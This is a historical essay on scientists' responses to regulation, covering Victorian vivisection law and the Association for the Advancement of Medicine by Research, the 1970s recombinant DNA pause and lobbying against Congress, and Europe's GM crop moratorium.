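Frances Power Cobbe, a writer who became the leader of the antivivisection movement, then collected more than 600 names for a petition to the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA). When the society's response disappointed her, she had a bill drafted, and it reached the House of Lords on 4 May 1875. The bill would have allowed vivisection only on registered premises open to inspection, and would have required anaesthetics unless the Home Secretary had given the experimenter a personal licence to do without them. The maximum fine was £20.

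Charles Darwin had heard about the petition in January. *Darwin's Revision*, a chapter of Rob Boddice's (2021) history of the defence of animal experiments, quotes Darwin's fear that physiology was "doomed to death in this country" if scientists did nothing. Darwin was also alarmed to learn that some experimenters repeated experiments needlessly or did not use anaesthetics when they could have. He therefore wanted a moderate law that would spare animals needless pain without holding back research. His friend Thomas Huxley, a biologist, agreed that such a law was right and added that it was the best way to weaken the enemy's campaign.

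The chemist and member of Parliament Lyon Playfair introduced their bill in the Commons on 12 May. It required a licence only for painful experiments. Painless ones were left unsupervised, including any that a scientist carried out under anaesthetic for the sake of discovery. The bill's penalties were harsher than those in Cobbe's, with fines of up to £50 and three months in prison.

Richard French, whose 1975 book was long the main history of the controversy, thought that the two bills had much in common and differed mostly because two groups had tackled a new problem separately. If he was right, a compromise was within reach in May 1875, but scientists' support for one was already collapsing. Huxley noticed that Playfair's bill might accidentally outlaw experiments in teaching. Burdon Sanderson, who had sponsored the bill with Darwin, withdrew his support and said he was delighted that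 "compromise is at an end". The government appointed a Royal Commission, an official inquiry, and both bills lapsed.

The commission heard 53 witnesses between July and December 1875. Its members included Huxley and Richard Holt Hutton, a magazine editor who opposed vivisection. Most of the experimenters testified that they already used anaesthetics routinely. But Emanuel Klein, who co-wrote the handbook, said that he anaesthetised animals only to avoid being scratched. French believed that without Klein's evidence, the commission would not have recommended any regulation. Huxley complained that Klein had done more for their enemies than the enemies could have done for themselves.

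### The Act and its first five years

The commission recommended a law in January 1876. In March, before the government had introduced one, a group of scientists met at Burdon Sanderson's house and founded the Physiological Society to protect their interests. They limited membership to forty working physiologists and made Darwin the first honorary member. The experiments on reactance would lead one to expect researchers to start organising, as they did, while the law was still only a threat.

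The government's bill, which drew heavily on proposals from the RSPCA, was stricter than either bill of 1875. It would have barred all experiments on dogs and cats, and any experiment without a medical use. Ernest Hart, editor of the British Medical Journal, rallied the profession against it, and the doctors won large concessions. The final Cruelty to Animals Act allowed experiments on dogs and cats. It also allowed experiments to gain new physiological knowledge, even if the knowledge had no medical use.

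Under the Act, anyone performing a potentially painful experiment on a vertebrate needed a licence from the Home Secretary. The experimenter had to keep the animal under anaesthetic throughout, and to kill it before it woke if it was seriously injured or likely to be in pain. An exemption from one of these rules, for example to study how an animal recovered, also required a certificate stating that the rule would defeat the purpose of the experiment.

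The president of a leading scientific or medical body had to sign every application, and so did a professor of a medical subject, unless the applicant was one. The Home Secretary could refuse a signed application, and could later revoke a licence or cancel a certificate. Inspectors visited the registered laboratories. A first offence carried a fine of up to £50, and a later one up to £100 or three months in prison, but nobody could prosecute a licensed person without the Home Secretary's written consent.

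On paper, the Act gave Cobbe's side more than Darwin's compromise bill had offered. It required a licence for operations under anaesthetic, which the bill would have left unsupervised.

The Physiological Society began to collect evidence of the Act's harm to research. In 1881 it sent out seventy questionnaires and received thirty replies, according to *Law and the Laboratory* (2021), a study of the Act's inspectors. No respondent reported that the Home Office had ultimately refused a licence, although some had obtained theirs only after long delays and heavy pressure. But respondents did report seven refused certificates, six damaging delays and five cases in which researchers had not applied because they expected a refusal.

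MPs raised other complaints in a Commons debate in April 1883, according to Hansard, Parliament's official record. Joseph Lister, the pioneer of antiseptic surgery, had gone abroad to do experiments he could not do in Britain. Lauder Brunton, who was looking for an antidote to snake venom, had waited so long for a certificate that his snakes had died.

These reports came from people who wanted looser rules, and more than half of those sent the questionnaire did not answer it. Still, the reports suggest that the Act did some harm in its early years. Boddice judges that it curtailed research for about five years.

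### The prosecution of David Ferrier

In August 1881 some 3,000 doctors came to London for the International Medical Congress, and the Physiological Society used the occasion to prepare a public defence of vivisection. It invited forty foreign physiologists, consulted them on strategy and commissioned magazine articles by eminent doctors. The Congress resolved without dissent that animal experiments were indispensable and that restricting competent people in performing them was undesirable.

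At the Congress, the neurologist David Ferrier defended his theory that particular parts of the brain controlled particular functions. That afternoon some delegates went to a laboratory at King's College to see two monkeys with parts of their brains removed. Cobbe's organisation, the Victoria Street Society, compared press reports of the debate with the Home Office's list of licences and concluded that Ferrier had broken the law. It prosecuted him in November. But Gerald Yeo, a physiologist, had operated on the monkeys and held the necessary licence. The court quickly dismissed the case, and the British Medical Association paid Ferrier's costs.

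Supporters were still collecting money for a testimonial to Ferrier when the physician Samuel Wilks suggested using it to found an association to defend science. The result was the Association for the Advancement of Medicine by Research, founded in spring 1882 under the presidents of the Royal Colleges of Physicians and Surgeons. Its first 52 subscribers gave £1,138.

Boddice thinks the campaigners provoked this reaction by going too far. He argues that the trial damaged their credibility and frightened doctors into organising, whereas French had considered it useful publicity for them. The sequence of events supports Boddice. In June 1880, nearly four years after the Act but before the trial, a scientific journal called for a "Biological Defence League", and its editors complained of apathy. After the trial, doctors who had never experimented on an animal paid to defend those who did.

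The physiologists themselves were hostile before the prosecution, though. They had founded their society before the Act passed, and they planned their publicity campaign months before Ferrier was charged. The new association also spent its first weeks on the licensing system, a grievance that the Act had created. The Act had already turned the few dozen people it restricted into opponents, and the prosecution then brought them support and money from the rest of the profession.

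Robert Reid, who moved a bill to abolish vivisection in the 1883 debate, told the Commons that critics had perhaps attacked doctors unwisely. He said their severity had caused "undisguised resentment" and led many doctors to support the experimenters when, in calmer moments, they might have judged otherwise. This is close to the alienation argument, and Reid had no reason to flatter the researchers.

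### Darwin's change of mind

Darwin was the most eminent scientist to have wanted a law, and the campaigners lost his support before the Ferrier case. In a letter printed in The Times in April 1881, he recalled that he had once thought an Act of Parliament advisable, but wrote that the one Parliament passed was very different from the one he had wanted. He now believed that the Royal Commission had proved the accusations against English physiologists false, and that anyone who held back physiology "commits a crime against mankind". Boddice reads the letter as an admission that trying to compromise had been a mistake.

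After Ferrier was prosecuted, Darwin pledged twenty guineas to help him and offered £100 to the new association. He declined to be its president, partly because of his health, and died the day before its first meeting.

Darwin already opposed Cobbe in 1875, when he backed a rival bill partly to defeat hers. But at that time he accepted that some experimenters caused needless pain and that a law should stop them. By 1881 he was defending the experimenters without reservation. The campaigners had lost a moderate who agreed with part of their case, because the law was stricter than he wanted.

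### How researchers took over the licensing

At its first meeting, in May 1882, the association's executive committee set up a group of eminent researchers to find the best way to promote research. The group decided that the main task was to remove the practical difficulties of getting licences, and the association wrote to the Home Secretary before the end of the month.

In public, the Association for the Advancement of Medicine by Research was careful not to demand repeal. In its *Memorandum of Facts and Considerations relating to the Practice of Scientific Experiments*, issued in June, it complained that officials had prevented valuable research and driven two eminent doctors abroad. But it accepted that restrictions on careless people could continue, and asked only for "no unnecessary obstacles" to responsible scientists.

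The Home Secretary, Sir William Harcourt, offered the association much more by proposing to consider only applications it had recommended. The two sides had settled the details by January 1883. Boddice reconstructs the procedure from the association's minutes, which French had not seen.

A researcher applied to the Home Office with the signatures the Act required. The Home Office forwarded the application to the association, at first to the private address of Philip Pye-Smith, one of its leading members. A standing sub-committee examined it. If the members had doubts, they made the applicant revise it before they returned it to the Home Office, so the Home Secretary rarely saw one he might want to refuse. Members did not have to stand aside when they had a conflict of interest. Burdon Sanderson and Sir William Jenner signed one early application, and both sat on the committee that then recommended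 it.

One application for experiments on dogs shows how much the association's support mattered. The Home Office sent it to a government inspector, who saw no reason to believe the experiments would advance knowledge and expected them to cause considerable suffering, probably out of proportion to any use. The Home Office then asked the association for "further observations" rather than refusing the application. Its committee resolved to support the experiments and sent a long letter in their favour. Within a week the Home Secretary granted the licence and the certificate.

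Harcourt told the Commons in the debate of April 1883 that he would grant no certificate without the association's recommendation, and presented this as an extra protection for animals. Boddice writes that nobody acknowledged this relationship publicly, and the Home Office did mark letters to the association "Pressing & Confidential", but only the handling of particular applications stayed secret.

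Harcourt explained that he could not judge for himself whether an experiment was necessary or whether a person was fit to perform it. Any Home Secretary would have had the same difficulty, and would probably have asked eminent doctors for help even if the doctors had been on excellent terms with Cobbe. The researchers' anger mattered because it had produced an organisation with money and famous members that was ready to take on the work and determined to speed up approvals.

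Critics had no comparable access. In 1893 a member of Parliament suggested that the government consult the RSPCA when it appointed inspectors. Most of the society's members accepted that medicine needed vivisection, and its proposals had shaped the original bill. The Home Secretary, Herbert Asquith, replied that if he had to agree with the antivivisection societies there would be no inspector at all. He treated a moderate organisation as part of the radical movement, as the alienation argument predicts, though he was a politician, not a researcher.

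### Was the Act a dead letter?

Boddice concludes that the association turned the Act into a "dead letter", and that experiments multiplied as a result. The official yearly totals, in which each animal counts as one experiment, appear in Hansard's *animals experiments* (1978), a Home Office answer to a parliamentary question.

| Before the arrangement | Experiments | Under the arrangement | Experiments |
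|---|---|---|---|
| 1878 | 481 | 1883 | 535 |
| 1879 | 270 | 1884 | 441 |
| 1880 | 311 | 1885 | 800 |
| 1881 | 270 | 1886 | 1,095 |
| 1882 | 406 | 1887 | 1,220 |

The average was about 350 experiments a year from 1878 to 1882 and about 820 over the next five years, so the increase began at roughly the time the association took up its role. The total then rose to 2,102 in 1890, 10,839 in 1900 and 95,731 in 1910. The Home Office had no figures for 1876 or 1877, and nobody had counted experiments before the Act, so any fall that the Act caused at the start cannot be measured. The number of licences changed little over the first six years, ranging from 23 to 32 a year.

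The association also cannot take credit for all of the later growth. Harcourt said in 1883 that inoculations, which researchers used to study infectious disease, were already by far the most common type of experiment done without anaesthetics. Bacteriology was expanding quickly, and drug companies later registered their own laboratories. The Home Office's leniency did not create this work, although a stricter policy might have slowed it.

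*Law and the Laboratory* disputes the phrase "dead letter", using notebooks that two inspectors kept in the 1890s. In January 1895 an inspector found a cat that a researcher named Fenwick had operated on without the right certificates, and the Home Secretary revoked Fenwick's licence. Later that month the same inspector caught Charles Sherrington, a future Nobel laureate, experimenting on cats without the proper certificate. Sherrington had to wait an extra month for the Home Office to consider his next certificates.

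French argued that officials enforced the Act mainly against weaker and less influential researchers, but Sherrington was then general secretary of the International Physiological Society. The Act also affected researchers outside London. In 1899 an inspector refused to approve new animal houses at Glasgow and St Andrews because of poor light or ventilation, and St Andrews had to change its plans.

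The inspectors were much less strict about pain. Two years after a physiologist removed a rabbit's thyroid gland, an inspector noted that the rabbit was "very fat". The physiologist's own paper describes what was probably the same rabbit as dull and inactive, with a poor appetite and falling hair. Inspectors came from the medical profession, and their reports to Parliament played down the breaches they found.

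Boddice is right that after 1882 the Act rarely stopped an experiment that a respected scientist wanted to do. But it still affected how researchers housed their animals and which procedures they needed permission for. Its effect on anaesthesia is harder to judge, because in 1871 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had already drawn up rules calling for anaesthetics wherever possible.

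The Act also became useful to the people who had fought it. According to Boddice, long after it had stopped obstructing them, they kept complaining in public that it shackled medicine, because the complaint suggested that the antivivisectionists had already won all they could reasonably ask. Harcourt similarly cited the licensing system in 1883 as a reason to reject Reid's bill. By then many campaigners had given up on regulation and wanted abolition. As Hamilton describes, the failure of the Ferrier case had convinced the Victoria Street Society that the law was unworkable, and the choice between regulation and abolition later divided the movement.

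This was a poor result for the campaigners. Research was reduced for about five years, but in that time researchers gained an organisation that then dominated the licensing for thirty years. The campaigners would not necessarily have done better by staying friendly, though. The friendliest offer they ever had was Darwin's bill, which would have put fewer experiments under supervision, and most of the physiologists behind it were losing interest within weeks.

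### How the association lost its role

For years, antivivisection societies attacked the association's position as improper, and a second Royal Commission examined how the Act was working. Its report of March 1912 recommended an official body to advise the Home Secretary on licences and certificates (Hansard, 1912). In February 1913 the Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, announced that he would carry out nearly all the commission's recommendations. He was increasing the number of inspectors to four, and the two new ones would be medical men working full time (Hansard, 1913).

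By March 1913 McKenna had appointed an Advisory Committee, and the association's role was over. The change did not give the critics much more influence. Six of the seven members McKenna named in Hansard (1913) were fellows of the Royal Colleges of Physicians or Surgeons. Hamilton describes the reform as making the old alliance official, with small adjustments. Researchers also had a newer organisation, the Research Defence Society, to argue their case in public. AIM25's *Research Defence Society*, an archive catalogue, dates it to 1908.

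McKenna saw no need for new legislation, since he could attach whatever conditions he wanted to a licence. Parliament's 1876 system of licences and certificates lasted until 1986, when a new Act replaced it but still required a licence.

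## Recombinant DNA: from a voluntary pause to a campaign against legislation

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In the early 1970s, some of the scientists closest to the technique feared that these bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer, toxins or antibiotic resistance.

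The molecular biologists of the 1970s were the first to criticize their own research, whereas Britain's physiologists had faced critics from outside the field. They asked one another to stop the work, and for the most part they did. Three years later, several of them were lobbying against laws to regulate it.

### The pause and the Asilomar conference

The first objection came in 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course about a plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. One of her teachers, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg was indignant but backed away from the experiment.

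By 1973 other Californian scientists had made gene splicing so easy that, as Berg put it, anybody could do anything. That June, molecular biologists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and published their letter. The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small group in April 1974. Berg later recalled that Norton Zinder, a member of the group, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments.

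In July they did. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the eleven scientists who signed their letter asked colleagues around the world to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would splice in DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and proposed an international meeting.

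Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, stopped experiments he had under way and sent out hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist, objected to the letter. The journal Nature had dropped a word from it, which made it seem to ban his long-standing research, and he wrote in to say he wished the Americans had been less pompous.

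About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in the last week of February 1975. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that their recommendations would become legislation. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without the restrictions that one working group had proposed. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained what lawsuits might follow an accident, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over the rules. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later that year, thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

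The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards. They then accepted the organisers' statement, with four or five people, including Lederberg and Watson, voting against it. Under the statement, riskier experiments would need stricter containment, and researchers were to use microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the following day. The voluntary pause had lasted seven months.

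In an open letter to the conference, scientists from the left-wing group Science for the People had called for the pause to continue until the public had a say. They argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. The signatories included Jonathan Beckwith, who had led the first team to isolate a gene. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

In June 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines based on the Asilomar statement. They bound only researchers with NIH funding, but *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how other federal agencies soon required them too and most companies chose to comply. The voluntary pause had become an imposed restriction, though the field had largely written the rules itself.

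### The Cambridge dispute

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing on Harvard's planned laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of Harvard, had talked to reporters about Frankenstein. The council obtained a three-month moratorium, later extended it by four months, and had the city manager appoint a board of residents to review the research.

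None of the board's members worked on recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a businessman, and they heard 75 hours of testimony, according to Park and Thacher's *Dealing With Experts* (1977). The board decided that the work could go ahead under the NIH guidelines if the universities also monitored for escaped organisms and strengthened their safety committees. The council wrote these conditions into a city ordinance in February 1977. *Dealing With Experts*, published in the magazine of Science for the People, called the conditions significantly stricter than the NIH's, while Time's *Doomsday* called them only slightly stricter.

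Harvard could do its experiments, but many of its professors were still furious about the seven-month moratorium. Chira reports in *Red Tape and DNA* that workers in one Harvard laboratory blamed the moratorium when a Californian team made a discovery they thought they could have pursued themselves. Thomas Maniatis, a Harvard biologist, moved his work to Cold Spring Harbor in New York. By then, Ann Arbor, San Diego and Princeton were debating their own restrictions, so researchers might face different rules in every university town.

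### Scientists against the Senate bill

That prospect led many researchers to ask Congress for a law. *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (Fields) reports that in the spring of 1977 they urged Congress to set uniform national guidelines, which they hoped would protect them from the cities.

Researchers liked Senator Edward Kennedy's bill much less. It would have created an eleven-member national commission to license and inspect laboratories, with six members who had never worked professionally in biological research. Local governments could still have set stricter rules. A rival House bill left regulation to the federal health department.

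The scientists organised quickly. Sullivan reports in *Legislating the Laboratories* that 277 participants at two research conferences signed protests in the summer of 1977. One group called the proposed rules "prior restraints" that could cost society improvements in health and farming. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, helped unite more than two dozen scientific organisations behind a common set of principles, and went with colleagues to put their case to Kennedy. He complained of a needless new bureaucracy, severe penalties and too much authority for lay people. But the coalition was open to regulation. It wanted the health department to set the standards and to be able to change them as needed, and Halvorson thought the House bill came close.

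People who had started the pause joined the campaign against legislation. Berg told Congress that attempts to govern "the content and methods of scientific enquiry" would put young scientists off the field. When a California legislator implied that he supported a state bill to make strict guidelines permanent, Berg wrote back that he was "unalterably opposed" to its intent. Zinder, who had asked in 1974 whether his colleagues had any guts, lobbied against a restrictive bill that had passed the New York legislature. Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it that summer, as Victor McElheny, one of the reporters at Asilomar, recounts in *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (Xconomy, 2015).

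Harvard and two other universities also formed a group called Friends of DNA, hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. They mainly wanted federal rules to override local ones. The chairman of the House committee even asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new version of the bill. Congressional staff told Chira that Harvard's lobbying was arrogant and aggressive, though the university's administrators thought it fairly ordinary.

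The lobbyists could also cite new evidence. Most experiments used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. In June 1977 about fifty specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed unanimously that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic disease. They had heard of tests on human volunteers that supported the belief that K-12 could not establish itself outside the laboratory. Halvorson also pointed to four years of experiments in which the added DNA had either reduced a bacterium's ability to cause disease or left it unchanged.

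### Why Kennedy gave up his bill

Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977. Distillations attributes his eventual withdrawal to opposition from scientists, which was intense, but he also had trouble with other senators. He strongly supported the right of towns such as Cambridge to set stricter rules, but congressional aides told Chira in June 1978 that many influential senators disagreed and that the bill would probably fail unless federal rules overrode local ones. The findings from Falmouth also gave him a respectable reason to withdraw, regardless of the lobbying.

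In 1978, House members tried a simpler bill that would have applied the safety rules in the NIH guidelines to everyone, including companies, for two years while a commission studied what should follow. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman, a member of the House committee's staff, quotes Fredrickson calling it "the most promising solution yet proposed". The bill cleared committee, as Kennedy's had, but neither reached a vote of its full chamber. Xconomy partly blames animosity between two House chairmen, and Zimmerman thought a large number of procedural amendments had stalled the 1977 bills.

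Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, and none became law. The scientists' campaign helped to stop them, but so did disagreement within Congress.

### How the guidelines were loosened

The NIH first relaxed its guidelines substantially in December 1978. It also added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of them non-biologists. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80 per cent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 altogether.

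In 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell, who had also attended, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH money.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together delayed research by two or three years at most. His estimate may be low, since he was defending a body he had belonged to. He also thinks the threat of legislation may have slowed the loosening of the guidelines, which had no clear procedure for revision until 1978.

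Some of the lost time was wasted even from a cautious point of view. Fredrickson points out that the rules restricted the experiments that could have shown whether the danger was real.

### Resentment or new evidence?

People who had called for a pause in 1974 were fighting legislation in 1977. They may have done so because they resented control by outsiders, or because they had learned that the risk was smaller than they had feared.

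The resentment predated most of the evidence. Lederberg warned about legislation at Asilomar, two years before Falmouth. Park and Thacher quote Sidney Udenfriend, a member of the NIH committee, who feared that letting non-scientists question work on DNA would "open ourselves up to all kinds of things". Zimmerman adds that nobody in the dispute ever proposed safety standards other than the NIH's own. If he is right, Kennedy's opponents were objecting to the people who would enforce the standards. Zimmerman worked on the legislation and was exasperated with its critics, but the coalition's principles support his account, since it could accept a law that kept the health department in charge. Harvard, too, would probably have preferred a law, as long as it overrode the city's.

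Curtiss's case best supports the other explanation. He had wanted stricter rules than Berg did, and by 1977 he had bred a form of K-12 too weak to live outside the laboratory. That April, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, he sent the director of the NIH a letter with evidence for looser guidelines. Wounded pride does not easily explain this. The NIH also went on relaxing its rules until 1982, well after the bills had died, and other industrialised countries relaxed theirs at about the same time. If scientists had used the evidence only to fight Kennedy, they would have had little use for it by then.

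But not all of the evidence was new. Anderson and a colleague had presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its DNA to other gut bacteria, and one working group had made similar calculations. Fredrickson thinks the conference moved too fast for participants to absorb these results. By 1977 scientists had had more time to think, and much more reason to want a reassuring answer. *Molecular Politics*, Susan Wright's history of the controversy, puts "new evidence" in quotation marks and discusses Falmouth under the politics of risk assessment. Wright had led opposition to the research at the University of Michigan.

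In February 1978 Berg drafted a successor to the 1974 letter. In it he cited more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, called the earlier fears exaggerated, and opposed legislation as undesirable and unnecessary. The bills were failing without it, so he never published it, which suggests that he had meant it largely for Congress.

The evidence explains why these scientists wanted looser rules, but resentment better explains why they fought so much harder against Kennedy's commission than against a health department enforcing the same rules. Uncertainty about the bills may have increased that resentment, as uncertainty did for the drivers in the experiments on reactance.

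Most researchers followed the safeguards, whatever they felt about Congress. Sullivan found in 1977 that they widely accepted the NIH guidelines as reasonable. There were lapses, as when a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the insulin gene with a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team then destroyed the clones and started again with another carrier. But researchers were angry at the prospect of a new regulator, and they did not turn against the precautions, which they had helped to design.

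### What became of the critics

Science for the People lost its main argument, which was that the public should decide what genetic research was for and who would profit from it. No American institution took on that job. The group's members also failed to persuade the NIH that revising its rules was premature. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a prominent critic, complained in 1978 that the restrictions were going only one way, "and that's down". Friends of the Earth accused the NIH of softening its rules before Congress could write them into law. The agency replied that its proposals predated the bill then before Congress.

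The critics had more success on who should take part in decisions. Scientists from the group had testified before the Cambridge board, which adopted stricter conditions than Harvard wanted. In the late 1970s the NIH committee added more non-biologists, including Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge board and had written in the group's magazine against leaving such decisions to scientists.

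Dissent was uncomfortable inside the universities. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research, told Chira that some professors who supported the public's right to check it had kept quiet while the administration lobbied. Berg, who debated the MIT biologist Ethan Signer on television, dismissed arguments like Signer's as "facetious".

Yet Robert Sinsheimer, perhaps the most eminent critic, kept his standing. He chaired biology at the California Institute of Technology, had urged caution at Asilomar, and warned the NIH in 1976 that any harm from new organisms would be irreversible. He failed to persuade most of his colleagues, but in 1977 he became chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and in 1985 leading geneticists came there at his invitation to discuss sequencing the human genome. His case counts against the idea that a field shuts out anyone who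 tries to slow it, although a senior scientist with a long record has protection that a student or an outside campaigner lacks.

### Whether the pioneers regretted it

Watson regretted signing the 1974 letter almost at once. By the time of Asilomar, before any city or senator had proposed a law, he was calling himself a "jackass" for signing it. He later called the pause a silly emotional response that scientists should be ashamed of.

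Berg was less sure. In 1977 he told a senator that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", and when a television interviewer asked him that March whether he would do the same again, he said he did not know. The worst of his troubles came from politicians and the public, but some came from colleagues who thought he had caused politicians to interfere in their work. By 1979 Maxine Singer, who had co-written the 1973 letter, was complaining that the NIH committee was turning into a "ponderous" regulator.

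The scientists felt better about the episode once the rules had loosened. Berg, who won a Nobel Prize in 1980, was proud of Asilomar in old age, though he admitted that the organisers had bungled things. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the conference had begun "an exceptional era for science". Baltimore thought that things would have been much worse without it. Scientists have since looked back to Asilomar whenever a new technique has worried them, and researchers on mirror life later called for a halt of their own.

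The pioneers were a handful of famous people, but Isaac Rabino surveyed 430 recombinant DNA scientists about public attention, political advocacy and lawsuits, and published the results in 1991. Most felt that they had gained from public attention to their field, while 34 per cent felt it had harmed them. Sixty-one per cent agreed that activists' lawsuits had made it necessary for scientists to be more socially responsible. Many also worried about public ignorance and feared that future lawsuits would make the United States lose its lead.

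Rabino's respondents resented public scrutiny less than Berg's letters of 1977 would suggest, but they were answering in a much happier time. All of them were still doing the research, so the survey missed anyone the controversy had driven out. Scientists could also be grateful for the money and prestige that public attention had brought the field while detesting the restrictions. By then, many of the activists' lawsuits concerned the release of engineered organisms outdoors, which had little to do with the laboratory rules of the 1970s. Scientists who agreed that lawsuits made it necessary to be more responsible might have meant that the activists had a point, or only that it was wise to avoid being sued.

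## Genetically modified crops in Europe: restriction without the scientists' support

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry DNA that scientists have altered in a laboratory. Most early commercial ones were transgenic, meaning they contained genes from other species, usually to help them survive a weedkiller or kill insects. In the late 1990s, European campaigners persuaded supermarkets and governments to reject GM crops, although most plant scientists thought they were no riskier than other new varieties.

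The campaigners had never been the scientists' colleagues and made little effort to win them over. Their restriction on transgenic crops has lasted more than 25 years, and even Scott Alexander granted that it had been effective. But in June 2026 the European Union exempted many plants made with newer techniques from most of the same rules, a change scientists had demanded for years.

### How approvals stopped

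By October 1998 the EU had authorised 18 GM plants, according to GMWatch (2004), a British campaign group. The EU authorised no more until May 2004.

The campaign began before the halt. IATP, an American farm policy institute, describes an alliance of environmental, consumer, farm, church and nature groups that already knew the subject well in April 1996, when the EU let Monsanto sell GM soybeans. The timing helped them because a month earlier, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease.

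The campaigners argued that nobody knew the long-term effects of GM food, that altered genes could spread to wild plants, and that patents would give a few companies control of the world's seed. Greenpeace called GM organisms "an unjustified experiment with food", as India Environment Portal's *Moratorium on GMOS* reports. Some of their environmental concerns later gained scientific support. In British trials between 1999 and 2003, fields of GM beet and oilseed rape had less wildlife than conventional fields, because farmers could use more effective weedkillers on them, though fields of GM maize had more wildlife than fields of conventional maize.

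Supermarkets moved faster than governments. Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm inputs under pressure from the European food industry*, attribute this partly to the growth of own-brand products, since retailers are blamed for problems with food sold under their own name. By 1999 every British supermarket chain had promised to remove GM ingredients from its own brands. Sainsbury, Carrefour, Delhaize and others formed a consortium to buy non-GM soya and maize. French chains extended the policy to their Spanish shops, and German retailers said they would not buy GM maize from French farmers.

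The EU had approved this grain as safe, so the supermarkets were going well beyond what the law required. Schurman's *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* argues that the industry's structure was a main reason the campaign succeeded in Western Europe. American soy exports to Europe fell from $2.1 billion in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 1999, according to The Nation's *The Politics of Food*, although soybean prices also fell in those years.

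Authorising a disputed GM plant required a qualified majority of EU member states, with votes weighted roughly by population, so a minority of governments could block it by withholding support, without passing a ban. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would suspend authorisations until the EU had rules on labelling and traceability. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called this a de facto moratorium but said ministers could not legally use the term. The Independent reported that eleven applications were waiting at the time.

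The halt ended in 2004, although governments had not changed their views. Scott reports in *Euro GM moratorium ends* that ministers deadlocked over Bt-11, an insect-resistant sweet corn, and the decision passed to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which approved the corn for food use on 19 May. A year later, 22 of the 25 member states rejected the Commission's proposals to lift national bans on particular GM crops, according to LabOnline's *EU ministers uphold sovereign right to ban GMOs*.

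By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. The EU denied that there had been a moratorium, but the WTO's panel found that one had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 and had caused undue delays for 24 of the 27 products in dispute (WTO, 2006). The panel also found that the national bans lacked an adequate risk assessment. The complainants had won on almost every point that mattered to them, but European farmers still grew hardly any GM crops.

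### How much the rules stopped

Laws passed in 2001 and 2003 replaced the informal halt. They required a risk assessment and public consultation before approval, limited approvals to ten years, and made companies trace GM material through the supply chain. Food needed a label if more than 0.9 per cent of an ingredient was GM.

The EU resumed approvals under these laws, but almost entirely for imports. It told the WTO (2010) that it had authorised 34 GM organisms since the panel began. Only one, a potato called Amflora that produced starch for industry, was for cultivation in Europe. Its developer applied in 1996, and the Commission approved it in March 2010. BASF, the German company that owned it, withdrew it in January 2012 and moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina.

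Europeans have grown only one GM crop on any scale, a Monsanto maize called MON 810. It was approved in 1998 and kills the corn borer, a caterpillar. Its area peaked in 2013 at nearly 150,000 hectares, more than 90% of it in Spain. Farmers worldwide planted about 175 million hectares of GM crops that year, so Europe had less than 0.1% of the total. By 2022 the European area had roughly halved.

Research on GM crops also shrank. In 2003 the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported that notifications of GM field trials had fallen by 76 per cent since 1998. Nearly 40 per cent of the companies and institutes that answered its survey had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years. Trials partly recovered after the moratorium, then declined again in the 2010s.

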